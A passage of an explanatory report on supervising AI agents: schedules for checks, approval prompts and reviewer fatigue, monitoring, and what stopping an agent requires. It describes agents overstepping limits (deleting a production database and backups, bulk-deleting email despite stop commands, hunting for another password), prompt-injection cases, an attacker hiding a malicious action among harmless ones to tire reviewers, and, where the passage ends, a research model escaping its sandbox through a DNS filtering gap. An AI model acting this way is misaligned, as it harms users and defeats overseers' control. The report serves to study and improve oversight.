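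Quick, fallible checks are still useful in combination with better ones. In an example from the same paper, an agent errs at 5% of steps and a perfect check takes as much work as two steps. Used alone, the perfect check should come about every 5 steps, and the total work is 1.81 steps per useful step. With a quick check after every step, the perfect check can come every 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41. The quick check takes a fifth of the work of a step, passes 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. If automatic tests do the quick checks and a person does the perfect ones, good tests allow the person to check about a tenth as often. This only works for errors that the tests can detect, so a person who is mainly looking for misunderstandings can't extend the interval so far.

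### Steps that carry more risk than others

Zhou and colleagues let the chance of failure vary from step to step. In one simulation they put four unreliable steps in the middle of a 16-step task, and the best schedule had more frequent checks there. But risk also depends on how much damage a wrong step does, and some do none.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates steps that change something outside the agent, such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file, from steps that only gather information. In simulated airline and retail service, 14–18% of steps made such changes. The researchers compared each run with a successful one and counted the extra or missing steps of each kind. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. For GPT-5, the figures were 87% and 4%, though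 the 4% could be due to chance.

The contrast arises partly because the benchmark scores a run largely by the final state of the airline's or shop's records, which a needless search doesn't change. But real customers also care more about what happened to their booking than about how many searches the agent made.

Cuadron and colleagues ask the user to confirm only the steps that change something, which interrupts about one turn in six. Combined with reminders of the rules and a tidier record of the conversation, this raised one model's success on airline tasks by 28% in relative terms and Claude's by 9%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation, and another AI model played the user, so the results don't show whether a person would tire of answering.

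### When to take back control

Risk can also change during a task. If an agent misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file, the misleading result may cause its next mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely:

current rate of incidents = base rate + what remains of the boost from each past incident

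The boost fades with time. To see whether real agents behave like this, the researchers fitted the model to logs of coding agents and tested it on 78 further sessions, which contained 52 incidents. It predicted the timing of incidents moderately better than a model that ignored earlier ones, with a likelihood about a fifth higher per incident. The model with a memory also did better on a second collection of 9,017 decisions by agents on other tasks. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

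Clustering changes how often a supervisor should check. If an incident temporarily raises the error rate from 1% to 4%, the square-root rule halves the interval, from 20 steps to 10 when a check takes as much work as four steps. Yan and colleagues also ask when the supervisor should take over the work. In their model, the supervisor either leaves the agent to work alone or directs the work with AI assistance and, when directing it, chooses how much effort to spend on checking. Directing the work takes a lot of resources but makes one incident less likely to lead to another, and every handover uses resources too.

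The researchers used reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to train a policy for this supervisor in a simulation. The policy tends to take over after a run of incidents, check less as quiet time passes, and then hand the work back. When the agent started in control, the policy achieved 93% of the improvement that a nearly ideal supervisor with full information would have made compared with never taking over. When the person started in control, it achieved 75% of the possible improvement compared with never delegating.

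The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly incidents triggered further incidents. In the standard simulation, with the agent in control at the start, it was best for the supervisor to direct the work 46% of the time. This share fell to 0.9% when the triggering effect was half as strong and rose to 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Higher handover fees made the supervisor leave control with whoever already had it.

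These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers decided how well supervision works. They also assumed that the supervisor notices incidents promptly, which is doubtful for errors that stay hidden until a check. The policy controls only how likely a handover is in the next moment. Yan and colleagues say that it is not an emergency stop and that a critical incident may need an immediate override. When an incident prompts a supervisor to take over, the policy helps to prevent the next incident but cannot undo the one that has already happened.

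### Before an action that nobody can undo

All of these schedules reduce the harm from errors by finding them sooner, which works if the agent can then repair them. Suppose instead that an agent is about to take an irreversible action, which has probability e of being wrong and would then cause a loss worth L steps of work. Checking afterwards, even immediately, leaves the expected loss at eL. A reliable check beforehand prevents the loss and takes c steps of work, so it is worthwhile whenever L is greater than c/e.

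With an error rate of 1% and a check that takes as long as four steps, the threshold is 400 steps, or a little over an hour of work if each step takes ten seconds. Deleting the only copy of a branch can easily destroy more than that. This condition does not depend on the interval k, so later checks cannot replace the check beforehand, however frequent they are.

The threshold is often much lower, because an irreversible action can make earlier mistakes permanent too. Suppose an agent has worked for 30 unchecked steps on a report and is about to email it to a customer. The chance that the report contains an error is 26%, and a check that takes as long as four steps is worthwhile if a wrong email would be worse than losing about 15 steps of work. But the supervisor has to check the report as well as the recipient's address, which takes longer.

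If irreversible actions are as rare as Anthropic estimates, checking each one would add only about 3% to the work. But they are hard to recognise, because it is easier to tell that an action changes something than that nobody can reverse the change. A cautious designer may therefore decide to check every change. If 16% of steps are changes, as in the airline and retail tasks, a 200-step task needs 32 checks, which take as much work as 128 steps. Coding agents change files so often that they could need even more checks, though most of those edits are easy to reverse.

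Automatic checks can do some of this work. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that holds back any action that would change outside data and lets the rest run. It then looks for facts that would show the held action is wrong, rather than checking whether the action seems right. In the branch case, such a fact would be that a colleague had added work to a listed branch that morning.

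*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking an agent's actions before they are executed. If the checker refuses a valid action, the agent can try again or ask someone, but a wrong action that gets through may be impossible to undo. The paper therefore sets a minimum level of safety first, then allows as many correct actions as that level permits. This order makes sense for irreversible actions, but when a file edit takes seconds to reverse, refusing a valid edit may be worse than allowing a wrong one.

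Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reach a similar conclusion by asking who can be held to account. They argue that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late", and that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should get beforehand. They also warn that the obvious checkpoint may come too late. Programmers usually review an agent's work when it proposes to merge its changes into the shared code, which is early enough to stop a bad merge, but not to stop the agent's tests from contacting an outside service or its commands from exposing a password.

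Public descriptions of agents seldom make clear whether an agent will stop for a check before it takes a consequential action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only 6 clearly described where a checkpoint came before a consequential action, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from a bad action. One person coded the sources, the sample was not random, and some products may have controls that their makers don't describe. But a customer choosing an agent has to rely on such descriptions.

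Stopping in time also achieves little if the person can't tell what they are approving. For a flight booking, Shi and DiFranzo would show the exact itinerary, final price, affected travellers and any restrictions, because a question such as "shall I proceed?" gives the customer none of the details they need to decide whether to refuse.

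## Approving actions one at a time

Approval prompts can stop an irreversible action before it happens, and they are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026.

An approval prompt stops a harmful action only if the person reads the request, understands what the action would do, judges correctly whether it should happen, and is free to refuse. If each condition held independently nine times in ten, the prompt would stop about two-thirds of harmful actions.

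### Reading the request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

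Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to approval prompts as the number of prompts grows. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of how often people catch a dangerous action when they approve actions one at a time. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a paid coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

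143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated approver, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The automated approver blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Both allowed another 110. If a person had also checked everything the automated approver allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

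Fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make them reliable.

The testers had none of their own files or projects at stake, and people who know that an environment is artificial have less reason to protect it. Developers working on their own code would probably refuse more often, but the experiment can't show how much more. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

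Anthropic published these results while announcing that the automated approver would become the default for most subscribers, so it had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) nevertheless agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the automated approver missed 11% of the commands.

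Having something at stake doesn't guarantee close attention either. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Developers who were aware of the risks were more likely to skip close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical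 systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

These are self-reports from volunteers. Quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible, but 21% said they often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review, which is harder to defend.

Code review shows a similar drift over several months, although reviewers check an agent's finished work rather than each action. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

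This could partly be a reasonable response to better agents, which the researchers could not rule out because they had no measure of code quality. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. The reviewers seem to have become less strict with agents in particular.

### Understanding what the action would do

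A person can read a whole command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and 31 of them involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. The prompts showed commands instead of their effects on files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. *Flowsh* (2026), which proposes a safer command line for agents, notes that a command's effects also depend on the context in which it runs. A command that was safe when a user approved it before may therefore cause damage the next time.

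Sometimes an action is dangerous because of the steps that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, or hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from its task. The agent copies the raw invoice data into report.csv and asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

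The recipient is correct, the user has allowed the agent to send files, and the file name is ordinary. A careful person who saw only this request would have no reason to refuse it. To see the problem, the user would have to know what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier.

People may overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but 63% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed. Some interviewees said they understood the output but not how the agent chose its actions or used their data. One had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

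### Judging it correctly

Two people who understand an action equally well may still disagree about whether it is safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had AI models play three reviewers and label 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones, but the disagreement is plausible. Whether an agent may install a new software package, for instance, depends partly on how much risk the project's owner accepts.

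*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people judge requests written in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven actions.

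The rate varied widely between actions. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may welcome a helpful call they forgot to request. Reading private messages or bank transactions is more serious, and about a third of the group allowed each.

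Yan's results also suggest that fatigue may not fully explain why people approve excessive actions. For a second group, an AI model allowed 8 of the harmless actions and asked the participant about the other 10 actions, including all 7 excessive ones. This group received far fewer prompts, and most of them deserved a refusal, but it still approved 46% of the excessive actions. A third group set its own rules in advance, answered about 11 prompts on average, and approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about.

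The third group's figure is hard to compare with the others because its participants saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. But cutting prompts by almost half did not make people more careful, so a designer can't assume that fewer interruptions will lead to better decisions.

Extra checking doesn't necessarily help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. A supervisor who relies on confidence may therefore approve the work that most needs another look.

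### Being free to refuse

People can refuse any approval prompt, but doing so takes time they may not have. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

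Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to take an action, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also reject 3% if the other 97% were harmless. Users are sometimes willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

An agent presents a plan before it has done much work, and a plan is usually easier to understand than a command. Rejecting one may only mean asking for a better version. These are good reasons to expect users to scrutinize plans more closely, but a higher rejection rate for plans wouldn't show that they do, because a plan also contains more things to object to. If a plan contains 16 separate decisions and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the user will reject about 39% of plans without paying any more attention to each decision.

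Approval rates for plans also depend on the product and its users. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment of another coding system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. It also warns that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. A plan that looks sensible may still leave out the action that will cause harm.

A refusal also has to have the effect the person intended. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while debugging a program. Codex stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. A user who won't let an agent open a password file may also want to rule out every other method that requires the password.

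### Why asking more often can make a system less safe

Turan models a system that gives each proposed action a risk score and asks a person about any action that reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold produces more requests. The reviewer's reliability, or the chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them, falls as requests accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before they tire. Each request beyond C reduces reliability by s, down to a minimum of r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

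Turan applied this model to the 125 coding actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, 64% of the actions went to the reviewer at the safest threshold, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

Suppose, for example, that an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If the system requests approval for 25 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops those 8 and the other 2 get through. If it requests approval for all 100 and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, between 4 and 5 get through. The 75 extra requests include only 2 dangerous actions, but they tire the reviewer and make the other 8 harder to catch.

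This works only if the scoring is better than chance. If the system chose at random which actions to ask about, each extra request would still give even a tired reviewer some chance of stopping a dangerous action, so asking about everything would be safest.

In this simulation, Turan chose the rate at which the reviewer tires instead of measuring it in people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, while Anthropic's testers made many. Suppose the reviewer in the smaller example stops 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards. On average, the reviewer then stops 1.4 of the 10 dangerous actions when the system asks about 25 actions, and 1.1 when it asks about all 100. Asking about fewer actions is still slightly better, but most of the dangerous ones get through either way.

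An attacker could exploit fatigue. In another simulation by Turan, an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

### Which requests deserve a person's attention

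A designer can save the reviewer's attention for decisions where a mistake would be serious or where the agent needs to know what the user wants. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a prompt when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It suggests generally requiring a preview, confirmation or explicit approval before high-impact actions, while logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation. Shi and DiFranzo would also focus attention on actions that affect people other than the user. The branch deletion meets several of these criteria.

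In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. More developers reported intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

The user knows what they meant by "old branches" and can quickly answer a question about it. Recognising a dangerous command often takes technical knowledge and constant attention, while a program can apply fixed checks consistently. A system should therefore ask for the user's judgement when the answer depends on what they want, and should not rely on them alone to catch dangerous commands.

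The type of action alone is a poor guide to whether it needs approval. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Reading changes nothing, but it can give an agent confidential information that it later sends elsewhere. Most file edits, on the other hand, are easy to undo. A system that asks for approval before every edit but never before reading would interrupt the user constantly and could miss the first step of a leak.

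Commercial agents have not always made it easy for users to choose which requests to see. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Many users who tire of the prompts therefore grant broad permissions in advance.

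### What a good request shows

Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a request affects decisions. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to four versions of an approval screen. Each participant judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions, on tasks such as email and purchasing. The table shows how often participants approved each kind of request and the median time per decision.

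| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

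People who saw all the facts made better decisions than those who saw only a short description. They approved far fewer unsafe requests and only slightly fewer harmless ones. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but there were so few participants that this difference could be due to chance.

The final version repeated the user's original instruction word for word, showed the exact action, stated in one sentence what that action would do in combination with earlier steps, and linked that statement to the evidence. In the invoice case, the screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and was about to send it to the auditor. The user could compare this with the instruction to send only summary totals.

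For the branch deletion, a similar request would quote the words "clean up old branches", list the branches and show that they are on the shared server. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether and how the user can reverse an action, so the request should identify any branch that has no other copy. The user could then see the misunderstanding and the damage it could cause.

Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that people need something concrete to inspect. Developers who examined line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive data, without close review. This may only mean that careful people read such displays. But an agent could preview other actions in a similar way by listing the files it would delete or the people it would email.

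Better requests still have limits. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless, and people may get used to clicking through even a well-designed screen. Participants also approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, whether they saw the full log or the organised version. One sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain such a chain.

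The summary can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues took the facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, because an agent that has misunderstood its task or followed hidden instructions may give a misleading account of what it did. They showed participants only correct summaries, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a false one.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduced an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A company should therefore judge its approval prompts by testing whether people refuse dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, instead of asking whether they feel in control.

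## Watching an agent and stopping it

A supervisor who doesn't want to approve every action can let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This kind of monitoring needs a working way to intervene, and each intervention has four parts. The supervisor has to notice a problem, understand what the agent is doing, decide to act, and have a stop that works in time. The agent keeps working throughout:

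actions after the first wrong one = (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop) / time per action

Suppose an agent acts every two seconds. The supervisor notices a mistake after a minute, takes 30 seconds to understand it and 10 to decide what to do, then presses a stop button that takes two seconds to work. By then the agent has taken 51 more actions, and a faster button would prevent at most one of them.

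A monitored agent keeps working when its supervisor goes to lunch, whereas an agent that needs approval waits at the next prompt until the supervisor returns.

### How Claude Code users supervise

In February 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

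The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute could miss a whole turn and be left to review finished work. Watching matters more in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed along with better models. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

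Anthropic collected these figures before it made its automated approver the default for most subscribers, so today's new users probably approve far fewer actions themselves.

### Better supervision or less of it

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check actions in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. The company therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

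The figures fit this interpretation, but they also fit a decline in supervision. Anthropic reports the approval and interruption rates separately, so they don't show whether the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also have differed from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and they would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February.

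A higher interruption rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean that users are paying closer attention either. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, but if experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, they would be interrupting slightly less often per minute than new users. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

The extra interruptions may or may not make up for the refusals that users give up, depending on how many approval prompts a turn contains. If a turn contains ten and a user rejects each one independently at a rate of 3%, the overall rate for Claude Code, the user refuses something in 26% of turns. If automatic approval then spreads to another 20% of sessions, about five fewer turns per hundred include a refusal and four more include an interruption. With only two prompts per turn, about one fewer includes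 a refusal and four more still include an interruption.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

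People seem to supervise agents less on difficult work. Among the tool calls that customers' systems made through Anthropic's public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was.

The best evidence for Anthropic's interpretation comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better results. But the agent improved over the same period, and a successful task may still include an action the user would have wanted to stop. A more direct test would be to plant dangerous actions in long runs and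 count how many of them supervisors stop in time, much as Anthropic later did with approval prompts.

### Agents that stop to ask

A supervisor has fewer problems to catch if the agent raises them itself. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

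The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

An agent that asks a good question does so before acting and tells the user what it is unsure about, so the user doesn't have to find the problem in a log or react faster than the agent. Asking for a missing password is also much safer than searching for another one, which is what the agent in Anthropic's incident log did.

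An agent will ask for clarification only if it recognises that it is unsure. The agent told to "clean up old branches" could have asked which branches the user meant, but it apparently didn't notice the ambiguity. Counting questions cannot reveal such cases, because an agent that confidently misreads a request has no reason to stop. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the count. Needless questions would probably tire users, as too many approval prompts do.

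### What developers watch and what they skip

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents work. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning, and those who did look at its reasoning or action log usually skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

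Participants relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Such signs can prompt a closer look but don't show what went wrong. The agent's own explanation may not help much, since another participant said it always sounded confident but estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time.

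Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer found that new instructions didn't get the agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If interrupting means throwing away the work so far, a supervisor has a reason to wait and hope the agent recovers.

Participants did most of their checking at the end and used four shortcuts to save time. The table lists the kind of error each shortcut can miss.

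| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Faults and requirements that the tests don't cover |
| Skim the output, the agent's reasons or a summary of changes | Small errors in work that looks plausible |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Mistakes that only an expert would recognise |

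One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code looked legitimate. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although both agents could have made the same mistaken assumption.

The shortcuts replaced careful work only in some cases. One developer approved every line of code for larger systems, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes. It makes sense to check larger systems more closely than prototypes, as long as an agent working on a prototype cannot reach anything more important than the prototype.

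Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted the interviews in July and August 2025 and did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The developers may have lost little by not watching short tasks. Not watching is riskier when an agent works for hours, because it may do much more damage before anyone reads the result.

### When the chance to intervene closes

Public incident records contain many cases where a person could not intervene effectively. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between people and agents broke down. It counts 242 of them as high autonomy, meaning that the agent led the work and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

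The taxonomy has 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can involve several. The table shows the six most relevant to monitoring and stopping an agent.

| What went wrong | All incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| Users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do | 38 | 19 |
| Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
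| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Affected people couldn't undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy | 42 | 20 |

Lack of time is the failure most concentrated among highly autonomous agents. It occurred in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others, as one would expect if agents act faster than people can respond. However, the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent, and the databases include only what journalists and others chose to report. Wang and colleagues therefore don't treat the counts as estimates of how often each failure happens in use.

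The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. They also count voice assistants and companion chatbots as agents, which most work on tool-using models does not. In many of the low-autonomy cases where a stop failed, a chatbot kept up unwanted behaviour after the user objected.

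A request that looked like routine administration led a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left, so the log could help an investigator but came too late for a supervisor to stop it. Even an immediate alert may not leave enough time to intervene. At a company called PocketOS, for example, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups in about nine seconds.

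Sometimes a person responds in time but fails to stop the agent. An alignment director at Meta, who worked on making AI do what people intend, saw an agent start deleting her email in bulk. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal agents. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

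She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act, so closer attention would not have helped much. Typing "stop" may only add text to the agent's prompt. The harness may not pass it to the model until the current command finishes, and the model may still respond by calling another tool. Ending the process does not depend on the model's response, because the model's requests have no effect without the harness. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control often had to do so from outside their usual interface, for instance through a second device or an administrator.

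A long period of good performance can also weaken supervision. In one fatal crash in the collection, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Supervising a coding agent is different from driving, but people may pay less attention to either after months without a problem, and an alarm does not solve this if they have learned to ignore it.

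### What a stop has to do

To stop an agent, the harness has to stop sending requests to the model and refuse to run any tool calls the model has already returned. But a command that is already running may continue without the model. If the agent has started a script that deletes 10,000 files, the script can keep deleting them after the model has stopped. Stopping the agent therefore also means ending running commands, cancelling scheduled ones and stopping any other agents it started.

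Queued instructions are easy to overlook. In another incident from the taxonomy, an attacker used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent transfer cryptocurrency. Nobody noticed the instructions in the queue until about $106,200 had left the wallet. A supervisor who halted the model but left the queue in place could still have lost the money.

The supervisor then has to revoke the agent's access. Passwords, access tokens and logged-in sessions can keep working after the agent's process ends, and another copy of the agent may be using them. Revoking them at the service that accepts them is more reliable than deleting them from the agent's machine, because the agent may have stored or sent copies elsewhere. If the supervisor stopped the agent because a token was stolen, the thief can still use the token until it is revoked. Revoking access does not retrieve data the agent has already sent.

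Once an agent stops, someone needs to decide separately what to do with its half-finished work. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system, some in the new one and some in both. Finishing the move could then be safer than leaving it incomplete, but a person or a trusted program should do it, not the agent that caused the problem. This is much easier if the system kept a record of completed actions outside the agent's control and saved a usable state before the move began.

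Actions that involve other people may be impossible to reverse. An incident-management bot at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians on unnecessary jobs while staff tried to stop it. Halting the bot would not have recalled the technicians already on their way. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list and then couldn't restore their place. Even if an agent stops when told to, someone has to contact the people affected.

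A pause is useful when the supervisor is unsure. If the harness saves the agent's state, the supervisor can investigate and then let the agent continue, so a false alarm only causes a delay. This also avoids the choice some developers faced between ignoring a suspicious run and abandoning it. Pausing is less suitable when another system is waiting for the agent to finish, such as a database that stays locked until a change is complete.

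### OpenAI's pause and its central halt

A halt failed at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. A research model was answering questions in a training run that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

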